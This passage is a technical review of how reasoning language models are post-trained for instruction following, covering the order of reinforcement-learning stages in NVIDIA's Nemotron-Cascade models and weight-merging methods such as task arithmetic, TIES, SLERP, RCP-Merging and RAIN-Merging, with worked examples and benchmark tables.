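The AIME 2025 score fell by 2.8 points at this stage. With 64 attempts per problem, Miller's example from earlier implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points for the difference, so the loss is probably real. Wang and colleagues link it to shorter traces and less varied outputs. Mathematics training then added 7.9 points. When they skipped the instruction stage and went straight from RLHF to mathematics, the results were very similar, which suggests that the instruction stage did no lasting damage.

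For the two-mode model, Wang and colleagues ran the instruction stage only with the trace off. The model's IFEval score without a trace rose from 50.1 to 90.4. With the trace on, it scored 85.3, slightly above its reasoning-only counterpart, while its AIME 2025 score rose only from 75.0 to 75.2. Training a model to follow constraints with the trace off can evidently also help it follow them with the trace on. Wang and colleagues also tried running the instruction stage before RLHF and got much worse results.

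### Instructions first, then preferences

NVIDIA's next model nevertheless used that order. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The instruction stage came first, lasted about 180 steps and used no reward model. It ran only with the trace on, because that gave higher scores on IFBench. Joint training on science questions, tool use and structured output came next, then a distillation stage, and only then RLHF.

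Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Instruction training lowered human-preference scores, but their version of RLHF hardly affected instruction following, so running RLHF later could raise those scores again. An early instruction stage also produced a good teacher for the distillation.

The model scored 83.13% on IFBench after the instruction stage and 82.9% after all training. Its final score on a newer version of ArenaHard was 83.5, compared with 67.7 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model.

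RLHF may have done so little harm because it had changed a good deal between the two projects. The first project ran it for about 800 steps with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The second ran it for about 30 steps with such a penalty, and used a reward model that reasons about pairs of responses before scoring them. Yang and colleagues also dropped the trace-off half of RLHF because it reduced instruction following by more than they could later recover.

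In both projects, the stage that did more harm to the other's gains went first. In the first project, RLHF lowered IFEval by 21 points, while instruction training lowered ArenaHard by less than 4, so it made sense to run instruction training second. In the second project, RLHF did less harm than instruction training. A developer can probably find the better order for a particular model by running each stage briefly to see which does more harm to the other's gains, and then putting that stage first.

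Yang and colleagues say less about reasoning at each stage. They used the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning as the mathematics teacher for distillation. In a trial on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, the teacher's level. The trial probably started from the model after the instruction and joint stages, in which case those stages had lowered the score by about 2 points. The finished model scored 92.4.

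Instruction training shortened traces in the first project. But in the second, too much of it made the model use more tokens than the constraints needed, so Yang and colleagues gave no reward to outputs that hit the length limit.

### What the stage records have in common

The clearest pattern appears when we compare only the reinforcement learning stages that rewarded instruction following:

| Model | IFEval before and after | AIME 2024 before and after |
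|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 → 83.3 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B, reasoning only | 45.5 → 83.3 | 86.4 → 85.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-14B, reasoning only | 56.2 → 81.3 | 88.4 → 89.2 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B, two modes | 50.1 → 90.4 (trace off) | 86.1 → 86.2 |

AIME 2024 scores never changed by more than 2 points. Qwen and DeepSeek mixed instruction-following training with other tasks, while NVIDIA did it separately, so neither arrangement seems necessary. This agrees with the controlled results in *To Mix or To Merge*, and the pattern also holds for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

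However, each row is a single run. The developers also tuned their recipes, chose which checkpoints to keep, and had little reason to publish failed attempts, so a team that copies one of these stages could lose more than the rows show.

Stable AIME scores don't prove that the models kept their reasoning traces on everyday requests either. These tables don't report valid reasoning rates or joint accuracy, and the nearest substitute is Qwen's test of mode switching.

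### Instruction-following scores in 2026

Many of the scores in this section and the earlier ones come from models released in 2025, and newer models follow instructions much better. The two NVIDIA papers give these IFBench scores:

| Model | IFBench | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 33.7 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 36.1 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 38.0 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
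| Nemotron-Cascade-14B | 41.7 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 70.2 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 71.5 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 72.6 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B | 82.9 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |

The 2026 figures date from March, and the leading models of late 2026 probably score higher. The change of stage order can't explain most of the jump between the two Nemotron-Cascade models, because Nemotron-3-Nano, which was trained from the same base model as the second, already scored 71.5.

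Some of the general rise in scores may come from training on similar constraints. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained on the dataset released alongside IFBench, which has different constraints from the benchmark but in the same style. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep following instructions over a long conversation. On Multi-Challenge, which tests this among other skills, Nemotron-Cascade-2 scored 45.3 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 60.0.

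## Adding instruction following by merging weights

Many developers publish an instruction-tuned model alongside a reasoning model. Weight merging combines two such models by doing arithmetic on their weights, which takes minutes, while reinforcement learning can take thousands of GPU-hours. With Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter pair, a good merge was as accurate as the original reasoning model and produced about a quarter less text. Other merges followed instructions worse than either original, apparently because they produced reasoning traces only some of the time.

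### Task vectors and the standard methods

Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the weights of a base model, and let $\theta_R$ and $\theta_I$ be the weights of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model trained from it. A task vector is the change that training made, so $\tau_R = \theta_R - \theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\tau_I = \theta_I - \theta_{\text{base}}$. Task arithmetic adds both changes to the base model:

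$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\tau_R + \tau_I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a model has only four weights. These are the changes to each weight under three methods:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning task vector | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Instruction task vector | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Task arithmetic, α = 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
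| TIES, keeping the larger half | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| DARE, dropping half (one random draw) | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

Weight 1 changed in opposite directions in the two models, so task arithmetic keeps only a third of the change from reasoning training. TIES first sets the smaller changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign, so weight 1 keeps its full +0.6. DARE sets a random share $p$ of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which leaves the expected change the same.

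Interpolation is simpler and doesn't need the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_R + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_I.$$

Substituting $\theta_R = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_R$ and $\theta_I = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_I$ shows that this is task arithmetic with strengths $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line:

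$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_R + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_I,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between them. This prevents the merged weights from shrinking, as they do on a straight line between two vectors that point in different directions. For closely related models it makes almost no difference. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, measured the distance between Qwen3-4B's reasoning and instruction-tuned versions as 7.9% of the latter's total length. That is an angle of about 4.5 degrees, at which the halfway point on the straight line is less than 0.1% too short.

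All these methods use only the weights, and a large change in a weight isn't necessarily important. Activation-based methods also run a small set of calibration examples through the models and record the activations or gradients. Fisher merging, for example, gives each model more influence over the weights its loss is most sensitive to. RegMean uses the inputs to each layer.

### Which models fit together

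Merging combines the two models weight by weight, so they need the same architecture, including the number and width of the layers. They should also share a base model or come from closely related ones, because two networks trained separately can implement the same function with different weights, and their average may not perform it.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that a mixture of two models from one base has a loss $L$ of at most

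$$L(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \le \max\{L(\theta_R),\, L(\theta_I)\} + \epsilon,$$

with a small $\epsilon$. The argument relies on a general result about models from the same checkpoint, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that a model will follow constraints or close its traces.

Reasoning and instruction-tuned models also tend to be further apart than the models people usually merge. Lan and colleagues compared the 7.9% distance above with the distances in two successful merges of ordinary fine-tuned models, which were 0.55% and 0.64%. When they used DARE to drop half of the changes between the Qwen3 models, the resulting model almost completely lost the ability to produce language, whereas ordinary fine-tuned models had still worked with 99% of their changes dropped.

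The choice of reference point for the task vectors, which interpolation doesn't require, also matters. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried task arithmetic on the same pair of models. The merged model scored 76.3 on IFEval with task vectors measured from the pre-trained base, but 39.0 with task vectors measured from the older two-mode Qwen3-4B.

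### Why separate weights are not enough

Merging can lose one of the two skills even if they changed different weights, because different weights can affect the same token. Suppose the score for starting a trace is $w_1 + w_2$. Reasoning training raises $w_1$ by 5, and instruction training lowers $w_2$ by 5. The task vectors $(5, 0)$ and $(0, -5)$ change different weights and are at right angles, but adding both leaves the score where it was in the base model. Huang and colleagues found that real task vectors of this kind are also nearly at right angles, as the next section discusses.

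The conflict is worst at the thinking delimiters, because a reasoning model expects a trace before the response and an instruction-tuned model doesn't. Suppose the reasoning model's score for starting a trace is 10 higher than its score for answering directly, and the instruction-tuned model's is 10 lower. If merging simply averaged the scores, the gap would be $20\lambda - 10$ and the probability of a trace

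$$P(\text{trace}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(20\lambda-10)}}.$$

This is 12% at $\lambda = 0.4$, 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. Real networks don't average their scores this neatly, but the example shows that a small change in the mixture can reverse the choice. One wrong word in a trace often does little harm, but a missing delimiter changes the status of everything after it.

### Interpolating between two versions of one model

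Wu and colleagues merged the weights of the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. They averaged results over 64 attempts per AIME problem and eight per prompt on the other tests. The last column gives the share of IFEval outputs that contained a closing delimiter.

| Reasoning share λ | AIME 2025 | Tokens, AIME | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens, IFEval | Closing delimiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
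| 0 (instruction-tuned) | 46.6 | 15,097 | 41.3 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 48.9 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 61.3 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 69.9 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 66.2 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 99.6 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 66.2 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 99.9 |
| 1 (reasoning) | 80.4 | 22,813 | 65.8 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100.0 |

As the share rose to 0.4, the model wrote much more on IFEval but almost never closed a trace, and its score fell by 13 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the response. The score recovered at 0.6, when nearly every output had a closing delimiter. At 0.5, the merged model could usually comply but did so unreliably. Its average score was only 68.8, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 93.0% of prompts, compared with 89.5% for the instruction-tuned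 model.

The mixture at 0.8 matched the reasoning model on all three tests while using 23% fewer tokens on AIME and 26% fewer on IFEval. However, this reasoning model already scored 3 points higher on IFEval than its instruction-tuned sibling, so merging had little room to improve compliance. The experiment is good evidence that merging can shorten outputs, but it doesn't show that merging can fix a reasoning model that ignores instructions.

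The best share depends on the model and the task. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, Wu and colleagues found that traces emerged between 0.5 and 0.8. Lan and colleagues found that harder tests needed a larger reasoning share. With the same pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, while scores on HMMT 2025, a harder competition, improved significantly only from about 0.69. Some of their mixtures also scored lower on creative writing, mainly because they mixed the two response styles or left stray thinking delimiters in the text. Merging to shorten responses can also reduce accuracy. *OckBench* (2025) reports accuracies of 22.0% for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20.0% for a mixture and 13.5% for the instruction-tuned model.

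The merging method seems to matter less than the reasoning model's share of the merge. Wu and colleagues conclude that interpolation beats TIES and SLERP, but they compare interpolation at its best share, 0.8, with TIES and SLERP merges that appear to be close to an even mixture. Their SLERP merge scored 62.6 on AIME, almost the same as interpolation at 0.5. In *GRIP*, Wu and Lin (2026) gave each method a reasoning share of 0.8 on the same pair of models. Interpolation, SLERP and TIES averaged between 75.7 and 76.5 over five reasoning tests, compared with 76.0 for the original reasoning model. Two methods that randomly drop weight changes averaged 74.2 and 74.8.

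So and colleagues also learned a separate share for each of 74 parts of the network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded short correct answers. The merged model averaged 76.5 and used 27% fewer tokens than the reasoning model, but training took about 42 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Their simpler experiments are more useful to someone merging by hand. Raising the reasoning share in the feed-forward layers from 0 to 1 increased output length by 178% and changed accuracy a lot, while raising it in the attention layers changed accuracy little. A share of 0.9 in the feed-forward layers and 0.5 elsewhere averaged 78.2, higher than the learned shares, so the main benefit of learning them may be shorter outputs. None of these tests measured instruction following.

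### Shielding the weights that matter for reasoning

A merge can also keep the entire reasoning task vector and add only part of the other one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RCP-Merging*, do this to add medical or financial knowledge to a reasoning model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_R + \lambda_D\, M \odot \tau_D.$$

Here $\tau_D$ is the domain model's task vector, $\lambda_D$ sets its strength, and the mask $M$ has a 1 for every weight change to keep and a 0 for the rest. To decide, they give weight $i$ a score on each domain example:

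$$C_i = S_i + \lambda_r \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} F_i\,(\theta_{D,i} - \theta_{R,i})^2.$$

$S_i$ estimates how much the domain model's loss would fall if weight $i$ were zero, so it is negative for a useful weight. The second term is the shield. $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the reasoning model's loss on reasoning examples, which measures how sensitive reasoning is to that weight. The shield therefore grows when the weight matters for reasoning or when the two models differ a lot. The mask keeps the change if $C_i$ is negative on most domain examples. (The published formula takes the absolute value of $S_i$, which would make every score non-negative and keep nothing, so the rule only works if $S_i$ keeps its sign.)

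Take a weight with $S_i = -0.02$, a difference of 0.1 between the models and $\lambda_r = 0.3$. If $F_i = 4$, the shield adds 0.006, the score is −0.014 and the change stays. If $F_i = 40$, the shield adds 0.06, the score is +0.04 and the mask removes it. These are the results of merging R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a medical model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
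| Reasoning model | 56.7 | 86.7 | 29.8 | 38.0 | 30.2 |
| Medical model | 0.0 | 81.5 | 2.2 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.0 | 63.5 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| TIES | 0.0 | 40.6 | 1.3 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| RCP-Merging | 33.3 | 84.3 | 18.4 | 55.5 | 54.1 |

RCP-Merging preserved the medical knowledge and most of the easier mathematics. AIME accuracy fell by 23 points, from 17 problems out of 30 to 10, although Yang and colleagues describe the reasoning as not significantly harmed. A GPT-4 judge classed an average of 14.3% of the merged model's outputs as gibberish, which is far better than 82.3% for TIES but still a lot for a model in regular use.

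The simple methods did much worse here than on the Qwen3 pair, possibly because the models were less closely related. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the merge used Qwen2.5-7B as the common base. The reasoning task vector therefore also included the extra mathematics training that separates those two base models.

Large gradients also may not identify the right weights to shield. *ReasonAny* (2026) compared merges that used only the weights with the highest or lowest gradients and found that reasoning depended on the low-gradient ones, which RCP-Merging shields least. A developer could replace the medical model with an instruction-tuned one, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and the shield doesn't specifically protect delimiters.

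### Tuning first, then merging back

Feng and colleagues make their own second model. They fine-tune a reasoning model on answers with an empty trace and accept that it may stop reasoning. Then they merge the tuned model with the original:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

They choose the largest $\alpha$ at which every output on a calibration set still has a non-empty trace. Checking this takes only about 20 tokens per prompt, because a model that skips its trace closes it immediately. The search and merge take about five minutes.

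They tested four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on two tasks, programming in Rust and summarising text. The general score averages MATH-500, IFBench and GPQA-Diamond. Each cell gives the original, tuned and merged models in that order:

| Model and task | Task score | General score | Outputs with a non-empty trace, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B, Rust | 56.9, 57.3, 60.7 | 45.4, 32.9, 46.0 | 100, 0, 98.6 |
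| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Rust | 30.6, 50.1, 41.6 | 51.0, 48.6, 50.8 | 100, 63.5, 100 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Rust | 46.2, 50.0, 50.0 | 59.9, 59.4, 59.4 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Apriel 15B, Rust | 62.8, 63.6, 66.5 | 56.9, 56.5, 59.4 | 100, 33.1, 100 |
| OpenThinker 7B, summaries | 83.8, 91.6, 88.2 | 46.9, 20.0, 45.0 | 99.7, 0, 100 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, summaries | 78.3, 81.3, 79.3 | 51.9, 46.0, 49.9 | 100, 0.8, 99.9 |
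| Olmo 3 7B, summaries | 88.9, 92.4, 92.4 | 61.6, 58.6, 58.6 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Apriel 15B, summaries | 95.6, 94.0, 97.0 | 58.4, 43.4, 57.7 | 100, 35.2, 98.9 |

The merged model beat the original on the target task in all eight cases, and merging almost completely restored the reasoning traces. In the most striking case, training on summaries cut OpenThinker's MATH-500 score from 84.8 to 14.7, and merging brought it back to 83.3. Merging sometimes removed part of the new skill. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept only 56% of its gain in Rust.

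Two simpler remedies did worse than merging. Stopping training before the traces disappeared left most models with much less of the new skill, because in five of six cases the traces collapsed within the first quarter of training. Forcing the tuned model to write a non-empty trace left the general score below the original model's in all six cases. Merging also worked after full fine-tuning, at least for OpenThinker on Rust. Full fine-tuning lowered the general score by 34 points and LoRA lowered it by 12.5, but merging raised both scores to slightly above the original model's.

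Choosing $\alpha$ by the presence of a trace can miss a drop in instruction following, though. Olmo 3 never stopped writing traces, so the rule gave $\alpha = 1$, which left the tuned model unchanged. Yet its IFBench score had fallen from 43.3 to 36.5 after training on summaries and from 40.3 to 35.8 after training on Rust. Some of this may be noise, since the original model's score differs by 3 points between the two sets of runs. The rule also misses traces that start normally but never close, which is how Olmo mostly failed in Twist and colleagues' experiments.

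Feng and colleagues didn't train on constraints, so it is unknown how much this method improves compliance. Each of their adaptations cost between $1.07 and $9.17, so it is cheap enough to try. If the training data is a general instruction dataset, the calibration prompts should cover every important kind of request, since reasoning traces can disappear on some kinds and survive on others. The test for choosing $\alpha$ should also include hard accuracy.

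### Solving each layer by least squares

Instead of choosing one share for the whole model, a developer can calculate the best compromise for each layer. Suppose model $i$ has a weight matrix $W_i$ in some layer, which receives inputs $x$ when that model does its own work. The merged matrix $W$ should give nearly the same outputs as each model on that model's inputs:

$$J(W) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - W_i x\|^2 = \sum_i \text{tr}\!\left[(W - W_i)\,C_i\,(W - W_i)^\top\right],$$

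where $C_i = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is the second moment of model $i$'s inputs. It records how strongly each direction of the input occurs. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$2\sum_i (W - W_i)\,C_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \Big(\sum_i W_i C_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose two models have weights $W_1 = (2, 0)$ and $W_2 = (0, 1)$ in a layer with two inputs and one output. If $C_1$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and $C_2$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the solution is $(18/10,\ 4/5) = (1.8,\ 0.8)$. Each merged weight is close to its value in the model that uses it most, whereas a plain average would give $(1, 0.5)$.

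Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, use this solution, which is the same as RegMean's. They write it in terms of changes from the base model, which is equivalent because the base weights cancel. They also allow a different weight for each domain and multiply the off-diagonal entries of $C_i$ by 0.9 to make the matrix easier to invert. Their main addition is to collect the inputs while each model reads its own answers, including its reasoning, instead of a fixed training corpus.

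They merged two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on code. The merge took about 10 GPU-hours, most of which went to generating the answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 50.0 | 43.3 | 91.8 | 71.3 | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| Code specialist | 26.7 | 30.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 69.3 | 53.6 |
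| Merged model | 50.0 | 38.3 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 67.5 | 61.1 |

The choice of answers mattered most on hard problems. Of the mathematics specialist's 256 answers, 19 ended in a repetition loop that ran to the 31,744-token limit. These 19 made up 7% of the answers but about 23% of the tokens, and $C_i$ weights every token equally. With all answers included, the merged model scored 34.2% on AIME 2025, the same as task arithmetic. With the looping answers removed, it scored 40.0%, just above the specialist's 39.2% in the same number format.

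Dropping wrong answers as well gave the same 40.0%, and the 95% interval for that version's gain runs from −1.7 to 13.3 points, so the benefit isn't certain. But loops are easy to remove. Yang and colleagues flag an answer if its last 20,000 characters compress to less than 5% of their length. The problem wouldn't have shown up on easier tests, because the merge that included the loops did slightly better than the specialist on MATH-500.

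Both specialists reason before they answer, so this merge avoided the conflict between a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one. Yang and colleagues prove that the method reproduces each model exactly if their inputs never overlap and reduces to an average if the inputs are identical. When a reasoning model is merged with an instruction-tuned one, both have received the same prompt at the start of the output, but the reasoning model should open a trace while the instruction-tuned model should answer. Least squares would probably give something close to an average there, and the delimiter that opens the trace is only one token among thousands in the fit.

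## RAIN-Merging: protecting the thinking delimiters during a merge

Unlike the merging methods so far, RAIN-Merging (Huang et al., ICLR 2026) protects the thinking delimiters. It adds the instruction-tuned model's task vector to the reasoning model's weights, after removing the parts that would change what the model does at the delimiters. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this raised the average of four instruction-following tests from 44.1 to 48.1 without lowering reasoning scores. Those scores also rose, but the evidence for that gain is much weaker.

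### Why nearly orthogonal changes still break traces

Huang and colleagues first checked whether training for reasoning and training for instruction following had changed the weights in similar ways. For each weight matrix, they took the 16 output directions that each kind of training had changed most and measured how much the two sets overlapped, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was below 0.1 in almost every matrix of the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

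They take this as evidence that the two abilities interfere little, but the evidence is weak because two random sets of 16 directions would have an overlap of about 0.06 in a 3,584-dimensional space, the width of the 7-billion-parameter model. The result suggests that the two changes are roughly unrelated, not that training has separated the abilities.

A low overlap also doesn't protect the output format, as the two-weight example in the last section showed. Huang and colleagues prove this more generally. A change to the weights leaves the delimiters unchanged only if it doesn't affect the model's token scores at those positions. Being at right angles to the reasoning task vector doesn't ensure this, and a change would almost never meet this condition by chance.

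Plain task arithmetic left about 35 of the 541 IFEval outputs (6.4%) without a closing delimiter. RAIN-Merging left none, with a 95% Wilson interval extending to 0.7%. Checking for the closing delimiter doesn't detect empty traces, so a developer should still measure the valid reasoning rate.

### Stage 1: removing the response to the delimiters

Each layer contains matrices that multiply an input vector $h$. If a merge adds $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$, the output becomes

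$$(W + \Delta)h = Wh + \Delta h.$$

The output stays the same for every input with $\Delta h = 0$. These inputs are the null space of $\Delta$, and the first stage edits $\Delta$ so that the inputs seen at the delimiters fall into it. For a single input, the edited matrix is

$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right).$$

Suppose that

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

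Then $\|h\|^2 = 2$, and

$$\Delta^{\perp} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original change sends $h$ to $(3, 3)$, while the edited one sends it to $(0, 0)$. Both send $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to $h$, to $(1, -3)$. Most inputs lie between these two directions and lose part of the change. For example, the original change sends $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$, and the edited one sends it to $(0.5, -1.5)$.

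With many delimiter inputs, stored as the columns of a matrix $H$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta\left(I - H(H^\top H)^{+}H^\top\right),$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which also works when some of the inputs are redundant. Huang and colleagues collected the inputs by running the reasoning model on 150 traces by DeepSeek-R1, with 50 each from mathematics, code and science. Two delimiters per trace give at most 300 inputs, so in a matrix with 3,584 input dimensions, the edit removes at most 8% of the directions. That leaves most of the instruction-tuned change in place.

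Using more traces protected reasoning better but gradually reduced the gain in instruction following, as one would expect if each new trace removes a few more directions.

### How far the guarantee goes

Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the merge can change the model's predictions at the delimiters. Let $\delta$ be the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is at most about

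$$\tfrac{1}{4}\|\delta\|^2.$$

(The paper has 1/8, which is too small. If two tokens are equally likely and their scores change by +0.1 and −0.1, then $\|\delta\|^2 = 0.02$ and the divergence is 0.005, twice what the published bound allows. The mistake doesn't affect the rest of the argument.)

The next step bounds the change in the scores:

$$\|\delta\| \le C_1\|\Delta H\| + C_2\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The projection makes $\Delta H$ zero, which leaves only the second term. The divergence is then at most proportional to $\|\Delta\|^4$, which is tiny if the added change is small.

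This inequality is the weak point, because a transformer's prediction at a delimiter also depends, through attention, on the earlier tokens in the prompt and trace. The merge changes how the model processes those tokens even if it leaves the delimiter's own inputs alone. A merge could therefore satisfy $\Delta H = 0$ and still change the prediction noticeably, a possibility that the inequality excludes only by assumption.

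The paper describes taking inputs at the delimiters themselves and doesn't mention moving the positions back by one. This is also open to question, because a model chooses each token while processing the one before it. The inputs at the opening delimiter affect whether the trace continues or closes at once, but the choice to close a long trace depends on the inputs at its last token.

The published algorithm doesn't make $\Delta H$ exactly zero either, because it adds the identity matrix to $H^\top H$ before inverting the sum, for numerical stability. In the example above, this would replace $\|h\|^2 = 2$ with 3 and leave a third of the original response, $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$. The remaining fraction is $1/(\|h\|^2 + 1)$, which is negligible in a real model because its input vectors have much larger norms.

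The guarantee is thus only approximate, so the measurements matter more than the guarantee. On 150 held-out traces, the divergence at the delimiters was 0.1224 after task arithmetic and 0.0065 after RAIN-Merging, a reduction of about 95%.

### Stage 2: scaling each attention head

The second stage sets how much of the edited change to add in each part of the network. It relies on attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Huang and colleagues assume that a useful head attends to the instruction while the model writes the words the instruction governs, but not while it writes the rest.

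To measure this, they mark three groups of tokens in each calibration example: the instruction $I$, the part of the response that it governs $R$, and the remaining response $U$. If the instruction is to end with "Any other questions?", $R$ is that phrase and $U$ is everything before it. Let $\text{Att}(t, s)$ be the attention that a head pays to token $s$ while the model processes token $t$. The head's alignment $a$ and leakage $\ell$ are

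$$a = \frac{1}{|R||I|}\sum_{t \in R}\sum_{s \in I}\text{Att}(t,s), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{|U||I|}\sum_{t \in U}\sum_{s \in I}\text{Att}(t,s),$$

averaged over the examples. The coefficient for the head is

$$\alpha = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{a - \rho\,\ell}{1 + \ell}\right),$$

where the clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The appendix sets the leakage penalty $\rho$ to 10.

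Take a ten-token instruction. Suppose that, while writing the governed words, a head puts 60% of its attention on the instruction, which is 6% per token, so $a = 0.06$. While writing the other words it puts 2% there, so $\ell = 0.002$. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{0.06 - 10 \times 0.002}{1.002} \approx 0.04,$$

and the head receives 4% of the instruction-tuned change. If it put 10% of its attention on the instruction while writing the other words, $\ell$ would be 0.01, the numerator would be −0.04 and the head would receive nothing.

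Feed-forward layers have no heads, so each receives the average coefficient of the heads in its layer. The merged model is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_R + \lambda \sum_k \alpha_k \Delta_k^{\perp},$$

where $k$ runs over the parts of the network and $\lambda$ is an overall strength. Multiplying a change by a number doesn't alter the inputs for which it gives zero, so the second stage needn't undo the first.

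With an upper limit of 1, the formula can only weaken the instruction-tuned change in a head, although the paper describes the stage as amplifying the parts relevant to instructions. The published formula also seems to omit a step. Attention weights sum to at most 1, so with a ten-token instruction $a$ can't exceed 0.1, and neither can $\alpha$. But in the published heat map of coefficients, the earliest layers reach the upper limit, so the code probably rescales the values somewhere.

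The derivation is loose too. It starts with every coefficient at 1 and approximates how the score $a - \rho\,\ell$ would change if the coefficients moved. It uses the current score in place of its slope, then drops the starting value of 1 for simplicity. Keeping the 1 would give $1 + (a - \rho\,\ell)/(1+\ell)$, and every head with a positive score would receive the full change. The formula is best treated as a rule of thumb and judged by its results.

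### Results for the 7-billion-parameter model

Huang and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their instruction-following average covers IFEval, CELLO, InfoBench and ComplexBench. The other average covers mathematics (the average of six tests), GPQA, Aider (code editing) and Arena-Hard (creative writing and other open-ended prompts). The table includes the simplest merges and AIM-TIES, the strongest competitor, which weights changes by how strongly they affect the model's activations.

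| Model | Instruction average | Mathematics | GPQA | Aider | Arena-Hard | Reasoning and general average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.92 | 47.27 | 29.80 | 33.33 | 62.86 | 43.32 | – |
| Reasoning model | 44.12 | 64.75 | 44.44 | 29.63 | 65.29 | 51.03 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.08 | 62.57 | 41.92 | 28.89 | 64.67 | 49.51 | 120.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 45.96 | 64.22 | 42.93 | 26.67 | 64.53 | 49.59 | 0.9 |
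| SLERP | 45.95 | 63.82 | 42.93 | 31.85 | 65.29 | 50.97 | 1.1 |
| TIES | 46.35 | 65.44 | 46.46 | 32.59 | 63.47 | 51.99 | 1.2 |
| AIM-TIES | 47.02 | 65.92 | 49.49 | 33.33 | 63.64 | 53.10 | 18.5 |
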